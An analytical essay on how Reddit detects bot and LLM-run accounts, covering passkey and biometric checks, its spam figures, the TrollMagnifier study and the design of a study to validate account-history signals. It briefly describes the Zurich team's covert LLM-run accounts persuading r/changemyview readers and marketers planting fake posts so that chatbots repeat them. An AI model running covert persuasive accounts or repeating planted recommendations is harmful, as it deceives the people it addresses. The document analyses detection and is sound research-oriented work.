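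Reddit starts a check when an account's behaviour suggests automation. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* gives posting speed as an example. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, also mentions signals from the account itself. Reddit doesn't seem to have said whether these include creation date or karma. Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, wrote that checks would be rare and not apply to most users. But Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025, so checking 0.1% of them would affect about 121,000 people.

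The simplest method is a passkey, a login credential stored on a phone, computer or security key and usually unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit is relying on passkeys and Face ID for now. In a podcast interview covered by Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026), Huffman said that someone has to touch or look at the device, which "proves there's a person there or gets you pretty far". The March announcement is more cautious. It says a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something" and doesn't prove individuality, so one person could confirm several accounts.

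A biometric service run by another company could prevent that. Huffman's example was World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, which uses a body scan to confirm that someone is a distinct person without asking for a name or document. The last option is a government ID check, also run by an outside company. Reddit would use it only where the law requires it, as in Britain and Australia. Huffman called these ID checks "the least secure, least private, and least preferred".

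Reddit may restrict an account that fails. PPC Land describes neither what the restriction involves nor how a person could appeal.

### Checks that begin with suspicion

Novaknown objects that Reddit asks for proof that a person runs an account only when it already suspects a bot. The check can therefore catch only bots that an earlier signal has flagged. If that signal is fast posting, an account that comments about once a day, as the Zurich accounts did, may never be checked.

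The check corrects some of the earlier signals' mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 accounts are LLM-run and that Reddit's signals pick out 100 of them and 95 human accounts. If Reddit restricted all 195, it would be wrong almost half the time. If it asks for a passkey instead, most of the people can clear themselves. Assume that a fifth of the 95 don't, because they refuse, lack a suitable device or no longer visit the site. The share of restrictions that are mistaken then depends on how many operators complete the check for their LLM-run accounts.

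| What happens to the 195 accounts | LLM-run accounts restricted | Human accounts restricted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit restricts all of them | 100 | 95 | 51% |
| Reddit asks for proof, no operator passes | 100 | 19 | 84% |
| Reddit asks for proof, half the operators pass | 50 | 19 | 72% |
| Reddit asks for proof, 90% of the operators pass | 10 | 19 | 34% |

The check's clearest benefit is that 76 people avoid a wrongful restriction. But it does not catch the 400 LLM-run accounts that the signals missed, and if most operators can pass it, most of the accounts that Reddit restricts will be run by people rather than LLMs.

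Reddit also plans to use reports from users as a signal, including comments in which people call an account a bot. Members of a subreddit may well notice oddities that software misses. However, many people use "bot" as an insult, as the accusations on Twitter showed. PPC Land describes users' fears that opponents could report people with minority views to force them through a check, and says Huffman's announcement described no specific safeguards against this.

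A passkey would give someone like Jenny Campbell, whom other users have repeatedly accused of posting a chatbot's writing, a quick way to satisfy Reddit. It would not help people who can't pass the check or whose proof the company rejects. One Reddit user said that Instagram had wrongly flagged her account as automated and that sending videos of herself had failed to restore it.

### AI-written comments from real people

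Passing the check shows that a person was present at that moment, but not that they wrote the account's comments. A member of the Zurich team could have unlocked a phone for any of its accounts, and a researcher reviewed the comments before they appeared. Reddit's check tests only whether a human takes part, so these LLM-run accounts could have passed it.

Reddit chose this limit deliberately. Huffman called AI writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and said Reddit's current focus is on having a live human behind each account, according to Engadget. Subreddits can still set their own rules on AI text.

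Reddit has good reasons not to ban LLM-written posts sitewide. Some people use a model to improve their English, as moderators told Lloyd and colleagues in 2023. Reddit would also need a reliable detector to enforce a ban, and detectors often do badly on short posts. Huffman also argued that voting and moderation already deal with low-quality posts: "Before there was AI slop, there was slop." His argument is fair for dull or repetitive posts but weaker for persuasive ones, because readers on r/changemyview gave the Zurich accounts upvotes and deltas.

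When an account mixes human and automated activity, a reader would learn little from the App label or its absence about whether a person wrote the comments. PPC Land gives the example of a moderator who uses a script for repetitive tasks but writes every comment in an ordinary browser. That account might get the label. An account whose comments all come from a model could be treated as human if a person posts them by hand. Huffman told users that Reddit would try to distinguish full automation from accounts over which a person keeps meaningful control, which is a sensible distinction for a platform to make.

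### Anonymity and the December age checks

Reddit could check every account instead of only suspicious ones, but many people use the site because it doesn't know who they are. Huffman has responded to privacy concerns by saying that Reddit wants to confirm "a person behind the account, not who that person is". According to Help Net Security, he promised that no system Reddit uses will reveal a person's real identity to Reddit, or their username and activity to the company that does the checking. Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian agreed that something had to be done about bots, but wrote, "I just don't know how to sell face-scanning to redditors".

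A passkey check for everyone would close the gap in coverage that Novaknown rightly points out, and it could stop many unattended bots, including those that Reddit's signals miss. But it would do little about accounts whose operators are present and willing to unlock a device, such as the Zurich team's. It would also burden millions of people, including those who opened a throwaway account to write about abuse or illness.

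Reddit announced on 7 December 2026 that it now also uses a model worldwide to predict which users are teenagers, and that it restricts their access to chat requests and mature content. According to GeekRadar's *Reddit expands teen restrictions worldwide* (2026), the prediction can use the account's age, email address and activity. Adults misclassified as teenagers can ask for a correction, but any verification applies only to the account on which they complete it.

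Account age is better evidence of how old the holder is than of whether the holder is human. Reddit's minimum age is 13, so the holder of an eight-year-old account should be at least 21, unless they broke that rule or got the account from someone else, such as by buying it.

The announcement also showed that some users strongly object to proving anything about themselves. *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement* (Sanders, 2026) reports that many considered deleting their accounts if they had to provide government ID. They also criticised Reddit's use of Persona, an outside verification company that critics had already accused of mishandling private data. Reddit had said in the announcement that few of its users are under 18 and that the vast majority won't need to verify their age. The users' objections concern age checks, but Reddit would probably face similar ones if it extended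 its bot checks to everyone.

### The July 2026 measures against planted marketing

AI chatbots often cite Reddit, so marketers have begun planting posts that look like ordinary customers' recommendations, hoping chatbots will repeat them. Tech News Day's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts* describes a subreddit about self-experimentation that changed its policy after such campaigns. Reddit responded that it uses human review and automated systems, and gives moderators tools to identify likely spam accounts.

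On 6 July 2026 Reddit announced that it was using large language models to find "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behaviour" that its older systems had missed. The table lists the company's main figures, including the number of account removals it reported in March.

| Reddit's figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 accounts removed a day | Accounts that Reddit took down, often before users saw them | Bots it missed, and people it removed by mistake |
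| About 25,000 posts and comments caught a day | Suspected spam that automated systems found | Spam that they didn't recognise, and genuine posts they caught |
| 23 million spam views blocked a day | Views that Reddit says it prevented | How Reddit counts views that never happened |
| Nearly 2 million votes revoked a day | Votes that Reddit judged inauthentic | Fake votes it accepted, and genuine votes it cancelled |
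| 20% less exposure to spam | The fall in how much spam users saw | Spam that Reddit never identified, and the starting level |

Social Media Today presents the 23 million views as the amount of spam Reddit is dealing with. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) and PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026) treat them as views that Reddit stopped, which makes more sense as a measure of its filters. Reports also disagree about the period of the 20% fall in exposure. The Star and Social Media Today say it happened over a year, while Engadget compares the first quarter of 2026 with the previous three months. A 20% fall every quarter would add up to 59% in a year.

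Exposure is the most useful of these measures for readers, but Reddit can count only spam it has identified at some point, so the total leaves out spam from LLM-run accounts that nobody ever catches. If marketers switched to posts that are harder to recognise, measured exposure would fall even if people saw as much planted marketing as before.

Reddit attributes the growth in detected spam to better tools, not to a meaningful increase in spam. This is plausible, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. Removal counts also depend on how often the same people try again. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company promotes brands through Reddit, told Bloomberg that Reddit had taken down some of the company's posts and that the company keeps producing new ones, so a single campaign can account for many removals.

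The revoked votes show that someone is trying to fake approval on a large scale and that Reddit can detect at least some of it. Moderators and ordinary users can't see who voted on a comment, so they can't tell how much of an account's remaining karma came from fake votes that Reddit missed.

Moderators made more than 52% of post and comment removals between July and December 2025, according to The Star. They can't see an account's connection or sign-up data, so they have to judge partly by what is on the page. The figure covers every kind of rule-breaking, so it doesn't show who finds most bots.

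Social Media Today also reports that Reddit reduced false positives by more than 40%. It mentions this alongside improvements in detecting spam and hate speech, so it's unclear which system the figure describes. The figure could also refer to the number of mistakes or to the share of decisions that were mistaken. Social Media Today doesn't give the starting level, which matters most. The table is based on the assumptions that the figure describes the share of account removals that were mistaken, that this share fell by exactly 40%, and that Reddit still removes 100,000 accounts a day.

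| Mistaken share before | Mistaken share after | People removed by mistake each day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 6,000 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 600 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 60 |

Any of these rows would fit the announcement. Reddit may know which is closest if its staff review a random sample of removals, but if it counts only successful appeals, it will miss the wrongly removed users who gave up and left. Novaknown reports that $847 million of the company's $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from advertising beside posts that it calls human conversation. That gives Reddit a strong reason to remove bots, but probably less reason to publish how many people it removes by mistake.

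## What a study that validated the signals would need

Reddit counts the accounts it removes but publishes no error rates, and most outside tests of account-history signals have used Twitter accounts chosen for convenience. No published study seems to have applied a rule based on these signals to a random sample of Reddit accounts and then independently established who ran each one. Such a study would be fairly easy to design, but finding out who runs the accounts would be hard.

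### The rule and the sample

The researchers should write down the rule, with its thresholds, before they see any results. A rule might flag every account that is under 90 days old and has fewer than 20 comments. The rule also has to cover unclear cases, such as whether a hidden history counts as a short one. Researchers who choose thresholds afterwards can easily mistake chance for a real signal. If they try 20 useless and unrelated rules on the same accounts, there is a 64% chance at least one passes a significance test at the conventional 5% level.

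Moderators usually form an overall impression of a profile rather than apply a precise rule. A study can test these judgments by having several moderators record a verdict on each account before they learn whether an LLM runs it. The researchers could show a random half of the moderators profiles without the age and karma. If that half did just as well, the two signals would add nothing to what moderators learn from reading the comments.

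The sample should come from the accounts people will apply the rule to. For a subreddit's moderators, that means the accounts that comment there in, say, a given month. A sample from all of Reddit would include many dormant accounts that no moderator will ever judge, and a random sample of comments would over-represent accounts that comment often. The researchers also need to save each profile on the day they sample it. Reddit removed most of the Zurich team's accounts within two weeks, so researchers who looked them up a month later would have found only the accounts that remained.

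### Who runs each account

Labels based on profiles would be circular, and the alternatives all have biases of their own.

| Source of labels | What it establishes | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that researchers run with consent | A language model writes the posts | The histories reflect the researchers' choices |
| Identity checks | A person is present | Many people won't respond |
| Platform takedown lists | The platform found a violation | Undetected accounts are missing, and the platform may have used age and karma |
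| Community lists | Several users took the account for a bot | Bots that nobody recognised are missing |

Only the first source gives certain labels for bots. Researchers would set up LLM-run accounts with the agreement of Reddit and the subreddits involved, which the Zurich team did not seek. To test account age fairly, they would have to keep some accounts going for a year or more. Members who know about a test will be more alert than usual, so the researchers could ask them to agree to a long test period without saying which accounts are involved. The results would measure the rule's recall only for the kinds of account the researchers thought of running, and would not show how common such accounts are.

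Identity checks work better for people, but non-response is a serious problem. Suppose researchers ask 5,000 randomly drawn accounts, 100 of them bots, for proof that a person runs them, and 3,000 people comply. The other 2,000 accounts are the 100 bots and 1,900 people who ignored the message, distrusted it or no longer use the site. Counting all 2,000 as bots would put prevalence at 40% when it is 2%. Many of the 1,900 would be quiet users, whom a history rule tends to flag, so mislabeling them would also make the rule look accurate.

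Researchers could also get reliable labels for humans by recruiting people through an ordinary survey panel and asking for their Reddit usernames and whether they use a model to draft comments. The rule's false positive rate is the share of these accounts that it flags. Volunteers are probably more active than the average user, so the researchers would need to recruit newcomers, people who mostly read and people who have wiped their histories.

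### TrollMagnifier and the takedown list

*TROLLMAGNIFIER*, by Saeed, Ali and colleagues, describes the most thorough attempt to extend a platform's takedown list to the rest of Reddit. Their detection system started from 335 accounts that Reddit had identified as Russian-sponsored trolls, presumably the ones on its 2018 list that had posted something. People probably ran most of these accounts by hand, so the system is not a bot detector, but it has the same problems with ground truth.

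Saeed and colleagues trained a random forest classifier on nine features. Three were the account's age, its number of comments and its number of submissions (posts that start a thread). The trolls averaged 21 comments, compared with 300 for random accounts. The other six features measured the account's overlap with known trolls, such as the share of its comments that replied to one. The classifier was about 98% accurate in cross-validation on the 335 trolls and 335 other accounts. The researchers then ran it on 53,763 accounts that had commented on the trolls' submissions or posted submissions with the same titles, and it flagged 1,248.

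The classifier's error rate in testing was about 2.2%, and 2.2% of 53,763 accounts is nearly 1,200. If it flagged innocent accounts at that rate, most of the 1,248 flags could be mistakes, so the number of flags isn't evidence that they were right. The calculation doesn't prove that most were wrong, because the error rate comes from only a few hundred accounts and may be lower for innocent ones.

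Saeed and colleagues looked for corroboration and found at least one of four further signs in 824 of the flagged accounts (66%):

- 298 had since been suspended or deleted;
- 304 had deleted some of their own posts or comments;
- 66 were created on the same day as a known troll;
- 359 had used at least one of ten words typical of the known trolls.

Those ten words include "people", "money" and "news", and ordinary Reddit users often delete posts. The creation date also overlaps with account age, which the classifier had already used. Saeed and colleagues don't report the same figure for accounts the system did not flag, so we can't tell whether 66% is high.

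Their evidence about the group as a whole is better. The timing of the flagged accounts' submissions correlated at 0.5 with that of the known trolls, compared with 0.07 for unflagged accounts. However, the classifier favoured accounts that were active in the same threads as the trolls. Innocent people in those threads would also have posted at similar times and about similar subjects.

To estimate how many trolls the system missed, two of the researchers read 20 unflagged accounts. One thought two were trolls, and the other agreed about one of those. Saeed and colleagues report this as a false negative rate of 10%, but it is the share of unflagged accounts that looked like trolls, not the share of trolls that went unflagged. If 10% of the 52,515 unflagged accounts were trolls, the system missed about 5,250 and caught at most 19%. The true share of trolls among unflagged accounts is probably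 much lower, since the two researchers were looking for inflammatory or off-topic messages, which plenty of ordinary people write, but 20 accounts are too few to tell.

Saeed and colleagues say they have no definite proof about the 1,248 accounts and that researchers desperately need rigorous ways to establish ground truth. They had sent their results to Reddit and were waiting for a reply. Reddit could have checked the flagged accounts against data that outsiders can't see, though it has not disclosed how it identified the original 335.

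### A census of the bots that users recognised

*Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, July 2026) is a census of 3,389 Reddit bots. Reddit users often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to an automated comment, and two websites have counted these replies as votes. Sun and colleagues collected the full posting histories of accounts with at least ten votes and sorted the bots into 18 types, including moderation tools, bots that answer commands and bots that post about games or politics.

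"Good bot" votes outnumber "bad bot" votes, and the operator of a covert bot that users have spotted may delete the account before it collects ten votes. Sun and colleagues therefore say that the census mainly captures long-lived, active and benevolent bots. If the history signals were tested on this census, a rule that flagged new accounts with few comments would miss most of the bots, and one that flagged old, busy accounts might do well. In TrollMagnifier's data, however, the trolls on Reddit's list had posted few comments. Two lists from the same site can thus support opposite conclusions about a short history, depending on how people found the accounts.

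The number of active bots in the census peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022. Sun and colleagues warn against concluding that Reddit has less automation, partly because language models may have made bots harder for users to recognise. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so this can't explain why the fall began, but it could explain some of the later decline.

The census would still be useful in a validation study, because researchers could use it to identify openly automated accounts and report them separately. Moderators don't need to know the age of those accounts to recognise them as bots.

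### How many accounts to check

The number of flagged accounts that researchers need in order to estimate precision *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The number of flagged accounts needed to measure precision is largest when precision is 50%. For a margin of five percentage points, it is 384. Suppose that 2% of accounts are bots and that the rule catches 80% of bots and flags 10% of humans. The rule then flags 11.4% of all accounts, so the researchers must draw about 3,400 accounts to get 384 flagged ones. To measure recall on 100 bots, they must draw about 5,000 accounts. If recall is 80%, the margin is then about eight points. The table gives the figures for other levels of prevalence.

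| Prevalence | Accounts flagged | Precision | Sample for 384 flagged accounts | Sample for 100 bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% | 7% | 3,600 | 10,000 |
| 2% | 11.4% | 14% | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 13.5% | 30% | 2,800 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 17.0% | 47% | 2,300 | 1,000 |

The figure of 384 is a worst case. If precision is about 14%, 185 flagged accounts are enough for a margin of five points. But a range from 9% to 19% is wide for an estimate of 14%, so the larger sample is better.

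The false positive rate is easier to measure, since nearly everyone in the sample is human. Among 4,900 humans, the margin of error is under one point. The researchers should report the rate separately for newcomers, throwaway accounts, people who hide their histories and people writing in a second language. If a tenth of the humans are newcomers and the rule flags 30% of them, the margin of error for that group is about four points. The study would need to recruit extra people from smaller groups.

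Checking all 570 flagged accounts but only 1,000 of the 4,430 that the rule passed would be less expensive than labelling all 5,000. This would work for precision but give an imprecise estimate of recall. The rule missed only 20 bots, so the 1,000 unflagged accounts would contain four or five of them, and the recall estimate could fall anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

The labels also have to be more accurate than they would in a balanced dataset, because a labelling error of 1% can make a rule look much worse or much better than it is. Suppose the labelling method wrongly marks 1% of humans as bots. In the sample of 5,000, 49 people are then labelled as bots along with the 100 real ones. If the rule flags those people as often as it flags other humans, measured recall drops from 80% to about 57%. If they are all quiet users whom the rule flags, measured recall rises to 87% and measured precision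 from 14% to 23%.

### How common LLM-run accounts are

These sample sizes depend on prevalence, which nobody outside the platforms knows. Twitter's disputed estimate of 5% dates from 2022, and Walsh notes that companies might have reason to misrepresent the number of bots on their platforms.

The best recent evidence for Reddit concerns the text of posts. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) used a detector to score 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25, to test whether AI-written posts were hiding a fall in human questions. The share of AI-written posts rose by only two to three percentage points more in communities where people ask for information, such as r/legaladvice, than in hobby communities such as r/knitting.

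That is a difference between two kinds of community, not the overall level of AI-written posts. If AI-written posts had increased by 20 points in both, the method would have shown no difference. Ibrahim and Zaki say they can't estimate what share of Reddit posts is machine-written. Their later period ended in November 2025, so it doesn't cover the past year's models.

Ibrahim and Zaki's test of 223,775 comments found no extra rise in the informational communities, but the detectors often fail on comments. One detector separated GPT-4o's replies from human ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.79 but scored only 0.55 to 0.66 on replies from three other models. A second scored 0.94 on GPT-4o and 0.85 on Claude Sonnet 4, but 0.77 and 0.70 on the other two. Ibrahim and Zaki also left out texts under 200 characters, which excluded more than half of the comments.

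Researchers could know exactly what share of a community's text is AI-written and still not know what share of its accounts are LLM-run. In a hypothetical community of 1,000 accounts, 20 are LLM-run and each human posts five comments a month. If the LLM-run accounts also post five each, they write 2% of the comments. If they post 50 each, they write 17%. A community with no LLM-run accounts could reach the same 17% if one member in six had a model rewrite every comment. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know which account posted which text. Ibrahim and Zaki collected no author data because following individual accounts could expose people in forums for grief or abuse survivors.

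### Access to Reddit's data

Reddit could do much of this work with its own data. Zachary Schutzman, one of the MIT researchers who tested bot datasets, argues that platforms should share what they know or suspect about bots, according to Walsh. Otherwise, he says, researchers will keep gathering accounts by hashtag and paying students to label them. Researchers' access to platform data has mostly been getting worse. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts, the year after Twitter ended free academic access (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Reddit's public API is due to close too.

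The main exception is the European Union's Digital Services Act. Article 40 requires very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. The duty applies only to services with monthly users equal to at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

The European Commission designated Reddit a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* lists 57.2 million monthly Reddit users in the EU, a figure Reddit supplied. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) includes sharing data with vetted researchers among the new duties. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, Reddit has until January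 2027 to comply, so researchers can't yet rely on Article 40 for Reddit data.

A study of covert LLM-run accounts in political subreddits should qualify, since the systemic risks include harm to elections and civic discourse. It is less clear that a study of fake product recommendations would. Applicants also need to know which national regulator is responsible. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission's press release named Ireland's regulator for Reddit, but its list named the Dutch one. The list still named the Dutch regulator on 6 November.

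Article 40 has a thin record so far. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications under it by the end of 2025, six of which the applicants had withdrawn. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches of the Digital Services Act. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access, and gave X six months to carry it out. X and Reddit should both be open to vetted researchers by early 2027 if they keep to their deadlines. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports a keynote by Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, in which Article 40 came across as helpful but imperfect.

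The researchers also can't be sure what data they will receive. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, observes that neither the act nor its detailed rules define "data", and that platforms interpret the word to mean aggregated, predefined datasets. Monthly removal totals would be useless for validating the signals, but some other aggregates could be enough. If Reddit applied the fixed rule itself, it could publish how many bots and humans the rule flagged and passed in each group, without exposing anyone's account. Outsiders would then have to trust Reddit's labels, unless an auditor could check a random sample of them.

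### Repeating the test

A good result would apply only to the operators active at the time. The researchers should run the same rule, with the same thresholds, on a new sample about a year later, because operators may have changed their methods by then, perhaps after reading the first study. With 100 bots in each round, a fall in recall from 80% to 60% would show up clearly, but the comparison would miss a fall to 70% more often than not.

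Both rounds should report recall separately for different kinds of bot. Suppose 75 of the 100 bots are crude spammers and 25 are LLM-run accounts. A rule that caught all the spammers and five of the LLM-run accounts would have a recall of 80% overall but only 20% on the LLM-run accounts, which moderators find hardest to judge.

### Results that would vindicate or refute the signals

The researchers should also decide in advance what would count as success, based on how people will use the rule. If 2% of accounts are bots, a flagged account is more likely to be a bot than a human only if the rule flags bots more than 49 times as often as humans (a likelihood ratio above 49). A rule that flags 10% of humans can't meet that standard, because even if it caught every bot, it would flag bots only 10 times as often. A rule that catches 80% of bots would have to flag fewer than about 1.6% of humans.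 For 90% of flagged accounts to be bots, which seems a more reasonable minimum for banning people, it would have to flag fewer than about 0.2%.

The standard is lower for a rule used only to choose which accounts to look at more closely. That use would be justified if the rule had a likelihood ratio of at least 5 for LLM-run accounts in both rounds and did not flag newcomers or privacy-minded users far more often than other people. The case would be stronger if moderators who could see account age and karma also made better judgements than those who saw only the comments.

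The signals would fail if the likelihood ratio for LLM-run accounts were close to 1. For example, if the rule flagged 12 of 100 LLM-run accounts and 10% of humans, the ratio would be 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.0. Even at the upper end, if 2% of accounts were LLM-run, a flag would raise the probability that an account is one of them only to about 4%. Moderators should then stop treating a young account or a short history as evidence that a language model runs it. They could still keep a minimum account age for posting if it makes abuse harder. Testing that would need a separate experiment, such as applying the minimum in randomly chosen subreddits and comparing their spam and number of newcomers with those of the other subreddits.
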